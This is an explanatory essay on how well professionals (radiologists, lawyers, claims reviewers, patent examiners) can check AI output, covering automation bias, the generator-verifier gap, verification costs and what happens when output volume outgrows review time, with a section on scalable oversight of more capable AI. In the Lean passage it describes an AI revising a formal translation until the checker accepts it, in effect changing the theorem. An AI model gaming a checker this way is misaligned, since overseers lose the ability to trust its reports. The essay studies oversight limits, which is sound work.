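# What professional review of AI output shows about the limits of human oversight

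## What does it mean for a professional to review AI output?

In professional review of AI output, a qualified person checks an AI system's work before it takes effect. Radiologists check scans that software has marked, doctors check draft messages to patients, lawyers check briefs, programmers check code, and insurers' reviewers check recommendations to pay or refuse a claim. The review usually ends in a sign-off, a formal approval that lets the work take effect and makes the reviewer responsible for it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, describes human review as a "load-bearing premise" of AI governance, since laws and deployment guidelines both assume that reviewers can still scrutinise what they approve.

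Suppose a radiologist is reading a screening mammogram with the help of a program called ProFound Detection. The US medical-device regulator, the FDA (2024), cleared this version of the program for sale. The exam is a tomosynthesis, a stack of thin X-ray slices through each breast. When the radiologist turns on the program's display, it shows up to three marks per view where the program has detected a mass, a distortion of the tissue, an asymmetry or a calcification. Each mark has a score from 0% to 100% for the program's confidence that the finding is cancer, and the case as a whole also gets a score. One mark, at 62%, is on a small dense patch in the left breast. The radiologist compares the patch with images from two years earlier, sees that it hasn't changed and dismisses the mark. She then checks the slices the program didn't mark, because they could also show a cancer, and records her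 assessment as benign.

US mammography rules (*Quality standards*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations) require each report to include the interpreting physician's name and an overall assessment from a fixed list that includes "Negative", "Benign" and "Suspicious". They don't require the report to mention software. ACR's *Reporting* (2019), guidance from the American College of Radiology, likewise requires the interpreting physician to prepare the report. Under the federal rules, that physician generally needs a medical licence, either specialty certification or three months of formal training in reading mammograms, 60 hours of documented teaching, and 240 exams read under supervision, and must then read at least 960 exams every two years.

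The same rules cover one doctor signing off another's work. Under the eCFR definition of direct supervision, the supervising physician reviews, discusses and confirms a colleague's diagnosis, and signs the report before it enters the patient's record. A radiologist reviewing software output has a mark and a percentage, but nobody to discuss them with.

### Three arrangements

People use "human in the loop" to describe jobs that have little in common. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist that a prediction, a recommendation, a decision and its execution are separate. Confusion about human review often starts when people treat them as the same. A useful test of any review arrangement is to ask what happens if the reviewer does nothing.

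In the mammogram case, the AI advises the radiologist, who makes the decision, and there is no report unless she acts. She has the whole image in front of her and would have to read it with or without the AI's marks. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that oversight of narrow tools like this one can work because the person adds context the tool lacks, weighs its reported strengths and weaknesses, and takes responsibility for the decision, without having to check how the tool works. Responsibility lies with the named physician, at least formally. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical diagnosis, contrasts unaided reasoning, for which an identified clinician answers, with algorithmic support, where accountability spreads across developers, deployers and users.

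In other settings, the AI writes a draft and a human edits and approves it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) opens with a coding agent that has finished a change and passed the tests, and a reviewer who is looking at a compact diff, the list of lines that differ from the old version. The draft waits until the reviewer acts, and if she approves it without editing, all of it stands. She starts from the draft, whereas the radiologist started from the image. Jarmak notes that the record in front of the reviewer may not show whether the tests exercised the behaviour that matters, or whether she saw the riskiest decisions at all. Omissions from the draft are even harder to catch, because there is nothing on the page to object to.

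A professional who approves AI output takes responsibility for it as if she had written it. But *Research with AI Agents* (2026), on the use of AI agents in science, says that only people who are actually able to check the output can bear that responsibility. It gives the example of someone who gets 10 to 50 references from a ten-minute AI literature search. The search saves her the work of preselecting papers, but she still has to read them. If she signs without reading them, she takes responsibility for work she hasn't checked.

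In the remaining arrangement, the AI decides and the human confirms in batches. For example, an insurer's software might sort a day's claims into "pay" and "refuse", and a reviewer might then open the list of refusals and approve them all with one action. The form shows that a person decided every claim, but the reviewer has only had an opportunity to object, and a claim that nobody opens goes the way the software sorted it. The signature still attributes the decisions to the reviewer and the insurer, although whoever set the software's criteria and the length of the list largely controls the outcome.

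Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, in which the reviewer can record a rejection and the action can still go ahead, from an effective gate, in which a rejection stops it. She would assign responsibility only where control exists. An article in JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, proposes legal duties for the companies too. The deployer would have to set up real collaboration between people and AI, the developer would have to demonstrate that the system is technically robust, and both would have to monitor it and report failures after release. These proposals respond to the problem that the signature alone often places responsibility on the person with the least say over the system.

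An organisation can slide from one arrangement into another without changing its paperwork. A radiologist who is running late and looks only at the marked spots has gone from making her own decision with the program's advice to confirming its findings, but her report looks the same. So the claim that "a human reviews every case" tells us little unless we know what the human looked at. Catching mistakes is also only one reason to have a person there. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), a legal treatment of the subject, also lists situational correction and the correction of bias. A reviewer who catches few errors might still be worth having for another reason, but people usually defend sign-off as a way to catch errors.

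### The basic terms

The generator is the system or person that produces the work, and the verifier is the system or person that checks it. For example, ProFound Detection generates marks and the radiologist verifies them. Both can be people, as when a trainee drafts a report and a senior doctor checks it. The generator-verifier gap is how hard the verifier's job is compared with the generator's, and it varies a great deal from task to task.

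Ground truth is the correct answer, established independently of the reviewer. The FDA's clearance documents summarise iCAD's own test of ProFound Detection, in which ground truth came from radiology reports, follow-up biopsies and pathology. The test set held 952 exams, including 251 with biopsy-proven cancer that an expert radiologist had outlined. Without ground truth, researchers can count how often a reviewer disagrees with the software, but not how often the reviewer is right to disagree.

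The detection rate is the share of errors in the AI's work that the reviewer catches, and the escape rate is the share that passes review. In the same test, the program running alone had a sensitivity of 0.90, which works out to 226 of the 251 cancers found and 25 missed. Suppose, hypothetically, that a radiologist using the program then found 15 of those 25. Her detection rate for missed cancers would be 60% and her escape rate 40%. iCAD ran the test without a physician, so it measures the program's errors but not how many of them a person would catch. Without earlier images to compare, the program also had a specificity of 0.59, which means that it wrongly flagged about 290 of the 701 exams that had no cancer. A radiologist working with it spends much of her effort dismissing false alarms, and she has to do that without getting into the habit of dismissing every flag.

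An error can escape because the reviewer looked and misjudged, or because nobody looked. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, separates the two in an experiment on briefs that contained wrong figures. The reviewers were AI models, so the rates do not carry over to people, but the pattern is clean. All 20 reviews that looked up a line exposing the wrong figure corrected it, and all 16 escapes came from reviews that never looked at such a line. When the experimenters told the reviewers that the drafter's error rate was 3%, though it was really 30%, 29 of 40 reviews looked nothing up, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. (That last figure is a share of all briefs. An escape rate is a share of the errors, so the two are not interchangeable.)

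Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. A radiologist shows it when she sees a shadow that would normally worry her, notices that the program has not marked it, and lets it go. Knowable Magazine uses a separate term, automation complacency, for trusting a machine when it misses something, such as blood in the brain on a scan. The broader sense of automation bias covers that too. Kottler, whom the magazine quotes, says that in both cases the AI shifts the radiologist's level of suspicion without the radiologist realizing it.

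The software is often right, so agreeing with it does not by itself show that a clinician relies on it too much. Sánchez distinguishes calibrated from uncalibrated reliance by how the clinician reaches her judgement. In calibrated reliance, she forms her own hypotheses before consulting the system, treats its output as one piece of evidence and looks into any disagreement. In uncalibrated reliance, the output anchors her judgement and she settles disagreements by deferring to it. He presents these as two ends of a scale and adds that nobody has observed them as actual types of clinician.

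### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation leaves people the part of the work they do worst and weakens the skills they need for it. Designers automate what they can and leave operators the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has been monitoring may handle the plant like a novice, just when something unusual has gone wrong and better than average skill is needed. The knowledge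 behind that skill comes only from doing the work and seeing the results, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Even an operator with plenty of practice would have to judge the work of a computer that was installed because it does the job better. Operators cannot follow the computer's decisions in real time, so they can only ask whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" where human judgement was inadequate to begin with.

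Not all of this applies to a radiologist or a lawyer. Bainbridge's operators watched a continuous process for rare faults, often with seconds or minutes to respond, whereas a professional reviewer takes one case at a time and can stop to think. Bainbridge granted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The half-hour limit on attention is therefore a weak guide to document review. The loss of skill seems more likely to carry over. The mammography rules already require steady practice, and a physician who falls short of 960 exams in two years has to requalify under supervision. But the count includes exams read with or without software marks, so the rule protects against disuse in general but perhaps not against losing the skill of reading without software, which is the kind of disuse Bainbridge had in mind.

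Recent writers have raised the same worry about AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that nobody should assume human oversight maintains itself, and recommends that oversight rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recommends scheduled unassisted practice in any skill a person means to keep, as pilots do by flying by hand at intervals. Both treat the reviewer's competence as something that costs money to maintain, but neither establishes how fast it declines.

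### From professionals to more capable AI

Some proposals for keeping advanced AI safe would have humans approve its work, including work that no human could have produced. The record of professionals reviewing AI output suggests an argument against relying on this. A radiologist or lawyer has training, a licence, personal liability and, most importantly, the ability to do the work herself. If these reviewers still miss errors, we should trust human approval less when the work is beyond human ability. Such approval could still be worth something, but less than its use in the professions might suggest.

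*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* goes further and interprets the evidence as showing that unstructured human review of a stronger system subtracts value while giving false assurance. The policing paper reaches a similar view by reasoning about general-purpose AI. It argues that if reviewers could already do the analysis themselves, the system would be redundant, and if they cannot, a meaningful check requires redoing the work the system was supposed to save. It concludes that an organisation can have the promised automation only to the extent that it relaxes oversight.

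The inference has two weak points: whether the professional record is as bad as claimed, and whether the cases are alike.

Sánchez finds randomised trials in which AI support improved detection in tasks such as reading mammograms, while the evidence that reliance on AI does harm comes from smaller or non-randomised studies. A reviewer may miss some of the software's errors and still do better than she would have done alone, so a count of missed errors should be accompanied by a comparison with her unaided performance. The arrangement that produced the good results also matters. Jessie Gommers, first author of a report from a Swedish screening trial, told ecancer that AI-supported screening still needs at least one human radiologist to read the images. Success under that arrangement is little evidence of how well a reviewer would do if she only confirmed a list produced by the software.

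Whether the cases are alike depends partly on why professionals miss errors. If the cause is haste, or an interface that hides the evidence, then a laboratory that approves a few important pieces of work slowly, with good tools, might do better than a hospital does now, even on harder material. If the cause is that people defer to a system that is usually right, a more capable system would probably make things worse. The policing paper's dilemma is also weaker than it looks, because it rests on the assumption that checking takes about as much effort as doing the work, which is false for some work. For example, anyone with a legal database can find out in a minute whether a cited case exists, even if they could not have written the brief well.

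## When is checking AI work easier than doing it?

A person can check a completed Sudoku in about a minute by confirming that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the solver kept the printed clues. Solving it might have taken an hour. Computer scientists formalize this difference in complexity theory, the study of how the work a problem needs grows with its size. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Sudoku on grids of any size belongs to NP. Nobody knows a method that solves every such grid in polynomial time, and most researchers believe there isn't one, but nobody has proved it.

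Checking is easier than solving only for some claims about a puzzle. Anyone can prove that a grid has a solution by showing one, but no comparably short proof is known for the claim that a grid has no solution, so a sceptic may have to work through the possibilities. Professional work contains both sorts of claim. A reviewer can check "this case supports our argument" by looking up the case, but "no other case undermines it" is a claim about every case the author left out.

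### How alignment researchers came to rely on the gap

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, adopted this idea because they wanted to supervise systems on tasks that people cannot do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares tasks that a human can perform to the complexity class P, and tasks that a human can only judge to NP. In the second kind, the machine has to find an answer that the human accepts on seeing it. The paper's example, from Christiano and colleagues (2017), is a simulated robot doing a backflip. A person might have no idea how to control the robot's joints and still be able to see whether it did the flip. By judging results in this way, a person can train a system to do things she could not do herself.

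The formula treats H as a procedure that is always right, but people make mistakes. Irving and colleagues warned that an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a human to detect. They gave the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than people do. Only someone roughly as strong can judge whether a move it proposes is good. As a remedy, they proposed having AI systems debate in front of the human judge.

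Later that year, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) made the idea an explicit assumption. In its proposal, a user gives feedback on outcomes, a model learns what the user wants from that feedback, and an AI agent trains on the model's scores. Users can train agents this way for tasks beyond their own ability only if, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". "Easier" could mean less labour, less effort or fewer insights.

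Leike and colleagues also noted that the assumption that checking is easier than doing can fail when there are very few possible answers, as with yes-or-no questions. This exception covers a good deal of professional review. A bare "no" contains no evidence, so the only way to evaluate it is to work out the question oneself. The same is true of a mammogram on which the program has marked nothing, or a recommendation to refuse a claim that comes without reasons. Leike and colleagues thought the assumption would hold again if the user also asked for an explanation, since evaluating an explanation is typically easier than producing one. That seems right when the explanation would look wrong if the answer were wrong, but an explanation can also consist of true statements and leave out the fact that should have decided the matter.

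### A model checking its own answers

Machine-learning researchers use nearly the same phrase for something narrower. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, asked whether a language model can grade answers well enough to improve on its own output. They defined the "generation-verification gap" between a generator f and a verifier g as

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J(f)$$

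Here J is average accuracy, û_g is the score the verifier gives each answer, and w is a rule for using the scores, such as keeping only answers that score at least 8 out of 10. If a model is right 40% of the time, and the answers that pass the filter are right 50% of the time, the gap is 10 percentage points. A gap of zero means that filtering did not improve accuracy.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question. On 4-by-4 Sudokus, which should be easy to check, only the largest models gained from checking their own work. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles unfiltered, and filtering its answers by its own checks added 17 percentage points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing. A task that is easy to check in theory can therefore still be too hard for a particular checker. On trivia questions, the gain from checking stayed below one point for every model, including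 one that answered 41% of them correctly. The researchers had expected this, because a model that never learned a fact has nothing to check its answer against. A lawyer with a database is in a better position because she can check an answer against information that neither she nor the AI had to remember.

In experiments that paired different models as generator and verifier, stronger verifiers widened the gap and stronger generators narrowed it, because a better generator's errors were harder to detect. A better system makes fewer errors, but the remaining ones may look right. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date, but the pattern is a reason to doubt that review gets easier as AI improves.

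Later work has kept the term "generator-verifier gap", with some confusion over its meaning. *The Future of Facts* (2026) addresses the gap on factual questions. Saad-Falcon and colleagues say their method, Weaver, shrinks the gap by spending more computation on verification. They use the term for a shortfall in verification, so a small gap is good, whereas in Song's definition a large one is good. In what follows, the term has its original meaning of how much easier it is to check a piece of work than to produce it.

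### Bounded and unbounded checks

How much easier checking is than doing can vary within a single piece of work. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a paper on university mathematics, distinguishes bounded checks, which confirm an answer with little effort and without reconstructing it, from unbounded checks, which need roughly the competence required to do the work. A student who could not solve a differential equation can still substitute a proposed solution into it and see whether the two sides agree. She has no similar check for whether it was the right equation to use. If the problem is about a growing population, judging whether growth will continue exponentially or level off takes knowledge of populations.

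Some bounded checks settle more than others. Substituting a solution into its equation shows whether it solves that equation. Another of Osano's examples, checking that a probability lies between 0 and 1, catches an answer of 1.4 but misses an answer of 0.3 when the correct answer is 0.6. Confirming that a cited case exists is more like the probability check, because it catches an invented case but misses a real one that is irrelevant to the argument.

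Osano thinks that unbounded checking can demand more competence than doing the work, because "a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid". He cites Selden and Selden (2003), who found that undergraduates often did badly at judging whether a proof was valid and relied on its format and symbols. He also extends Bainbridge's worry about fading skills to people who have yet to acquire them. Students who have AI do their work may never become able to check it, a problem he calls "verification instability". His main experimental evidence is a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly a thousand secondary-school students. Compared with students who never had the tutor, those with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor scored higher in practice but lower on a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints and withheld answers did not lower exam scores. Osano cautions that this is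 one short study, and that the exam tested whether students could do mathematics, so it bears only indirectly on whether they could check it. The study is also weak evidence about radiologists who trained for years before they had any software.

### The gap between a claim and what a tool checks

Software can do some checks with near-perfect reliability and still leave open the important question of whether the thing it checked matches what the author claimed. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) divides any such check into three parts: the claim (what the author says), the artefact (what the tool runs) and the verdict (what the tool reports). A good tool connects the artefact to the verdict, but it cannot check whether the artefact matches the claim. For example, a Sudoku program that checks only rows, columns and boxes will accept a grid in which the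 solver changed one of the printed clues, even though that grid solves a different puzzle.

The same thing happens with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows by strict rules, but someone, now often an AI, first has to translate the theorem from ordinary mathematical language into Lean's. Bastounis and colleagues, whose work Eigner and colleagues draw on, examined a published Lean version of a claimed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. They found mismatches with the original text, including an estimate that used m+5 derivatives where the text had m+4, so Lean had correctly verified a statement the author didn't make. If the AI keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it, as often happens, it is rewarded as much for changing the theorem as for proving it.

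Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can always tell whether such a translation is faithful. Their result rules out a method that works for every possible input, but a mathematician can still compare one formal statement with one theorem. That comparison is often far shorter than checking the proof, since a three-line theorem may have a hundred-page proof. A proof checker can therefore replace the long check with this short one, provided that somebody does it. It is uncertain how often anyone will. According to Eigner and colleagues, OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, with Lean versions of about 42% of the main results.

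Ordinary professional checks also may not test what the reviewer needs to know. A program can pass every test and still not do what the customer wanted. A citation tool can confirm that *Smith v Jones* is a real case without checking the brief's claim that it supports the client.

### What it costs to check a brief

*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error in legal drafting. A lawyer can check for errors of commission, such as an invented citation or a misquoted source, by comparing the draft with the record. Williams says the only way to check for errors of omission, such as a controlling case that the draft never mentions, is to redo the work the tool was meant to do. This is slightly overstated, since a specialist may notice at once that a famous case is missing. But she can notice only the absence of cases she already knows, and a New York judge whom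 Williams cites named the neglect of controlling appellate decisions as a major problem in AI-generated filings.

An example with invented figures shows how the time spent checking adds up. Suppose a lawyer takes 10 hours to write a brief, and AI drafts it in 0.2 hours with 20 cited cases. Confirming that a case exists takes three minutes, so checking all 20 takes an hour. Reading a case closely enough to see whether it supports the point takes 20 minutes, or 6.7 hours for all 20. Searching for important authority that the draft omitted takes another 4 hours.

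| What the lawyer has checked | Total hours, with drafting | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| The cases exist | 1.2 | 8.8 |
| The cases exist and support the points | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| All of that, and nothing important is missing | 11.9 | −1.9 |

The bounded check takes an hour, so the lawyer keeps nearly all the time she saved by having AI draft the brief. Reading the cases uses up most of that time, and once she has also searched for omissions, she has spent longer than she would have spent writing the brief herself.

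The result depends on the assumptions. If she already knows half of the cases well, the total with a full check falls to about 8.6 hours and she saves time. The baseline may also be too low, because a brief by a junior colleague would need review too. If that review takes two hours, the fair comparison is with 12 hours, and using AI takes roughly as long. Checking time also depends on how the draft presents its evidence. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that a scientific paper's author structures the argument once, while every reader who verifies it has to reconstruct it. A draft that gave the exact passage behind each citation might cut the reading considerably, though a passage can mislead out of context.

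*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) measures the burden of checking software with a "Verification Tax", the cost of testing, review, security checks and rework divided by the cost of generating the code. The paper warns against simply minimising this ratio, because skipping tests would lower it. In the brief example, measured in hours, the tax for the full check is 58.5. Using the AI with only the existence check saves 8.8 hours out of 10, yet the tax is still 5. The ratio also rises when generation gets faster, even if checking takes as long as before. To decide whether to use the AI at all, the lawyer needs to compare the time for drafting plus checking with the time the work would take by hand.

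### Does checking always cancel the saving?

*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that AI often has negligible net value in legal practice because lawyers must verify whatever it produces. Yuvaraj bases this duty to verify on three premises: AI models have no built-in connection to factual accuracy, nobody can see how they reach their answers, and lawyers have strict duties of honesty to the court. He defines net value as the efficiency gain minus the effort of verification, and he expects the need to verify to grow correspondingly with efficiency. His summary for general readers, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), calls this a hypothesis and applies it to research, drafting and document review.

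The bottom row of the table is the sort of case Yuvaraj has in mind, and he may well be right about a brief that a court will rely on. Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, which agrees with him, imagines 10 hours' worth of research that produces 25 citations, and guesses that checking them could take eight hours or more. Those figures are also illustrative. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's critique, objects that Yuvaraj has no time-and-motion data, and in particular none showing that cases found by AI take longer to verify than others. It adds that lawyers have always verified the work of juniors and experts. But the critique doesn't measure anything either. It claims that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one, but as a reader pointed out in the comments, that claim is weakest where the draft has left something out.

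The general form of the hypothesis looks too strong, even without data. Looking up a case takes three minutes whether the draft took 10 hours or 10 seconds, so a faster tool does not by itself make checking take longer. Higher stakes call for deeper checks, and Law Journal Newsletters (2026) summarises the tension as light verification for low-stakes tasks and heavy verification for core legal work. But a lawyer can always put the draft aside and write the brief herself, so she never has to lose more than the time she has already spent on it.

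Citations are not the only AI output that is quick to check. If a lawyer asks for a table of every date in a ten-page contract, she can check it for errors and omissions in a few minutes, because anything the AI missed has to be somewhere in those ten pages. Omissions take longer to find when the material to search has no clear limit, as with all the case law that might bear on an argument. Document review, one of Yuvaraj's own examples, usually has a clear limit. Williams notes that in older software-assisted review, which sorts a fixed set of documents into relevant and irrelevant, lawyers can measure what share of the relevant documents the software found. They could test an AI's sorting the same way, by checking a sample instead of rereading everything.

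In other cases a partial check is enough. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, which Williams discusses, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task, and she can verify less where earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results. One option Williams lists is for the lawyer to verify what she can, accept the remaining risk and certify the filing, though she may still be liable for what she missed. Whether that is sensible depends on how likely a mistake is and how long it would take to fix. If a missed case would take 40 hours to put right, and the four-hour search would be sure to find it, the search is worth doing only when the chance of a missed case is above 10%. In an internal memo, the mistake might take only two hours to fix, so the search would never save time.

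Nobody can tell her whether the chance is 2% or 20%. Williams found no body of evidence on how often legal AI tools fail at particular tasks, how badly they fail, or how easy the failures are to detect. So although partial checking is often reasonable in principle, lawyers who do it are guessing at the risk. The paradox also assumes that lawyers will check the output and lose the time they saved. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), an economic model of automation, predicts that people will use the output unverified where verification costs too much. In the legal brief example, the lawyer would stop at the second row, save 8.8 hours and still sign the brief.

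### Images, briefs and claims

In all the main kinds of professional review, a complete check takes about as much effort as doing the work. These kinds of review differ in how much a reviewer can verify with checks that take little effort.

Legal drafting is the most useful example. A lawyer can check citations, quotations and dates against their sources without forming a view of the case. Judging whether the argument is sound takes more work, and working out what is missing takes more still. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Position* that readers of AI output in general can check its explicit claims against documents, but not the patterns of reasoning that the model absorbed in training. This matters less for a brief than it might seem, because the lawyer can assess the argument on the page without knowing how the model arrived at it.

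Claims decisions probably fall in the middle, and exactly where depends on what the software provides. If it recommends refusal because the policy expired in March, a reviewer can look up the date. If the stated reason is that a treatment was not medically necessary, she has to read the patient's file and make a medical judgement, which is most of the original job.

Checking software's reading of medical images takes a lot of work relative to doing the reading. Judging a single mark takes a radiologist's full training, and confirming that the software missed nothing means reading all the images. But the search is limited, since any visible cancer is somewhere in the images in front of her, and a full reading takes far less time than a full search of the case law. A claims reviewer with a list of unexplained refusals can check it only by deciding every claim herself.

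## What happens when output grows faster than review time?

A reviewer who needs ten minutes to decide a claim properly can't decide 100 claims in an hour. *Flow-by-Flow* states this limit as an inequality. V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time that one item takes at the depth the institution requires, and C is review capacity, the reviewer time available in the period. Reviewers can check everything properly only if

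$$V \times L \le C$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that an office reviews 1,000 items a week at six minutes each, which takes all 100 hours its reviewers have. If 5% of the items contain an error and the reviewers catch 80% of the errors, they catch 40 and miss 10. AI then triples the volume, and the office hires no more reviewers. Reviewing 3,000 items at six minutes each would take 300 hours, so the reviewers can either give each item two minutes or give 1,000 items the full six minutes and approve the other 2,000 unread.

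If p is the probability that an item contains an error and d is the detection rate, reviewers catch Vpd errors and miss Vp(1−d). The middle column below assumes that a two-minute look catches half of the errors. The last column assumes that the office picks the 1,000 items at random.

| | Before | Tripled, two minutes each | Tripled, a third reviewed fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors present | 50 | 150 | 150 |
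| Errors caught | 40 | 75 | 40 |
| Errors missed | 10 | 75 | 110 |
| Errors caught per 100 items | 4 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

If volume triples and reviewers spend only two minutes on each item, they miss 7.5 times as many errors, because there are more errors and they catch a smaller share of them. The 50% catch rate for a two-minute review is a guess. If the true rate were below about 27%, the office would catch more errors by reviewing a third of the items properly and leaving the rest unreviewed.

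Software can take over some of the checking. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), an economic model of how AI changes the demand for people who do work and people who judge it, gives an example in which machines can do 20% of the checking and reviewers have time for half of the rest, so 60% gets done. If volume doubles, that share falls to 40%, but if machines could do all of the checking, it would stay at 100% at any volume. Bounded checks done by software can therefore keep pace with output, and the shortage falls on checks that need a person's judgement. The model doesn't estimate how many errors remain in the unchecked part.

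### Why the misses may not show

The office's manager sees only Vpd, the number of errors her reviewers caught, and not the row of missed errors. The AI's error rate is still 5%, but she might conclude that it has improved, because the reviewers used to find an error in 4% of items and now find one in 2.5%. The share of approved items that contain an error has risen from 1% to 2.5% (assuming that reviewers correct the errors they catch). If the reviewers fully check only a third of the items, they report 40 errors a week, exactly as before. To find d, she needs a count of the errors that got through, and she can't get that from the reviewers' own records.

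*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), a paper on organisations that run many AI agents, describes what happens when decisions arrive much faster than anyone can verify them. People still approve the decisions, but as a formality, and they rely on proxy signals instead of understanding what they approve. *Flow-by-Flow* gives a submitter's affiliation and reputation as examples of such signals.

*The Supervision Paradox* (Naito, 2026), a preprint by the same author that preceded *Flow-by-Flow*, bases a theory of sudden failure on this gap in the feedback. Organisations would normally expand their use of AI until lawsuits, regulators and lost customers made further expansion unattractive. But those penalties follow only from errors that somebody has found. If reviewers find few, use keeps growing and errors accumulate until one causes visible harm. The investigation then uncovers others of the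 same type, and the penalties arrive all at once.

That could well describe contracts, where a drafting mistake may go unnoticed until the parties go to court. Naito offers no data on how often this happens, though, and describes the preprint's curves as conceptual. The theory also applies less well where the people harmed can recognise the mistake. A patient whose insurer wrongly refuses to cover a drug may appeal, and her appeal gives the insurer some of the information its reviewers missed.

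### Would a more accurate AI solve the problem?

The manager could reply that p will fall as AI gets more accurate. With 3,000 items and a detection rate of 50%, p would have to fall from 5% to about 0.67% to bring the misses back to 10 a week. If she only wants to return to the old share of bad approvals, 1%, p would have to fall to 2%.

The right target depends on where the extra items come from. The share seems a fair standard for claims that somebody would have had to decide anyway. But if the extra items are speculative patent applications that exist only because drafting has become easy, every extra miss adds harm, so the count matters. *Flow-by-Flow* uses the count for any field where mistakes have severe consequences. In its example, AI triples applications to an agency and better screening halves the error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by 50%.

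Naito goes further in the preprint and argues that expected losses must grow without limit as volume does, because p can never reach zero. This doesn't follow, because if the error rate halves every time volume doubles, the number of errors stays the same. At a p of 0.33%, the office in the example would let through only 10 errors a week with no review.

A better objection is that d may fall as p falls. *Flow-by-Flow* cites visual-search research in which people disproportionately missed rare targets, and an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* concludes that an organisation whose incentives ignore the cost of vigilance will either overpay for supervision or lose it without noticing. But if reviewers catch half of the errors now, catching none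 would only double the misses, so the office would still be far better off with an AI that made a seventh as many errors. Declining vigilance can therefore cancel a small gain in accuracy, but it can cancel a large one only if volume also rises.

### What patent examiners did with less time

The argument so far depends on reviewers letting more through when they have less time. The best evidence that they do comes from the US Patent Office before generative AI. US law presumes that a patent application meets the requirements, so an examiner who can't find and write up a reason to reject it has to grant it. A shortage of time therefore makes approval more likely, as it probably does wherever reviewers have to explain an objection but not an approval.

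In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used an oddity in the patent office's promotion system, where each step up the pay scale cuts an examiner's hours per application by roughly 10 to 15%. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner gets 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14. In compound tools, one of the simplest, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

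Frakes and Wasserman followed about 9,000 examiners through their promotions, using more than a million applications that the office decided between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner with herself at other grades, so the results don't simply reflect a tendency to promote lenient examiners. Supervisors also assign applications within a small technical unit roughly at random, so senior examiners probably weren't just getting better inventions.

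An individual examiner's grant rate rose by 18.6 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14, against an overall average of 68%. Adjusted separately for years of experience, the rise was 10.3 points. Examiners also seem to have reviewed applications less thoroughly. The share of cited earlier work that they had found themselves, a crude measure of searching, fell by 5 points, or by 2 after the adjustment for experience. Rejections for obviousness fell by 5 points as a share of all rejections. These take the most time because the examiner has to combine several earlier documents to show that the invention was an obvious step.

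To judge whether the extra patents were weaker, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application. On average, 44% of these inventions won patents at both offices. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at both than those granted by GS-7 examiners. The foreign decisions are an imperfect measure of whether a patent should have been granted, but the result suggests at least some of the extra grants were mistakes.

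Promotion also brings less supervision, which could produce the same pattern. An examiner can sign off some of her own decisions partway through GS-13, and all of them at GS-14. But grant rates rose even at earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in supervision, and the more time-consuming kind of rejection fell most. Grant rates jumped at each promotion and then drifted down the longer an examiner stayed in the grade. This looks more like examiners learning to work with less time than supervisors relaxing and then gradually becoming strict again. Frakes and Wasserman concede that supervisors may have relaxed informally at the lower grades, so the study doesn't completely isolate the effect of time.

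The study also can't provide a value for d, because nobody knows how many of the applications deserved rejection. The examiners were checking work by people, with hours set by a schedule that had barely changed since 1976, so the study isn't evidence of what happens when AI output grows rapidly. It supports one step in the argument, that reviewers are more lenient when they have less time per item.

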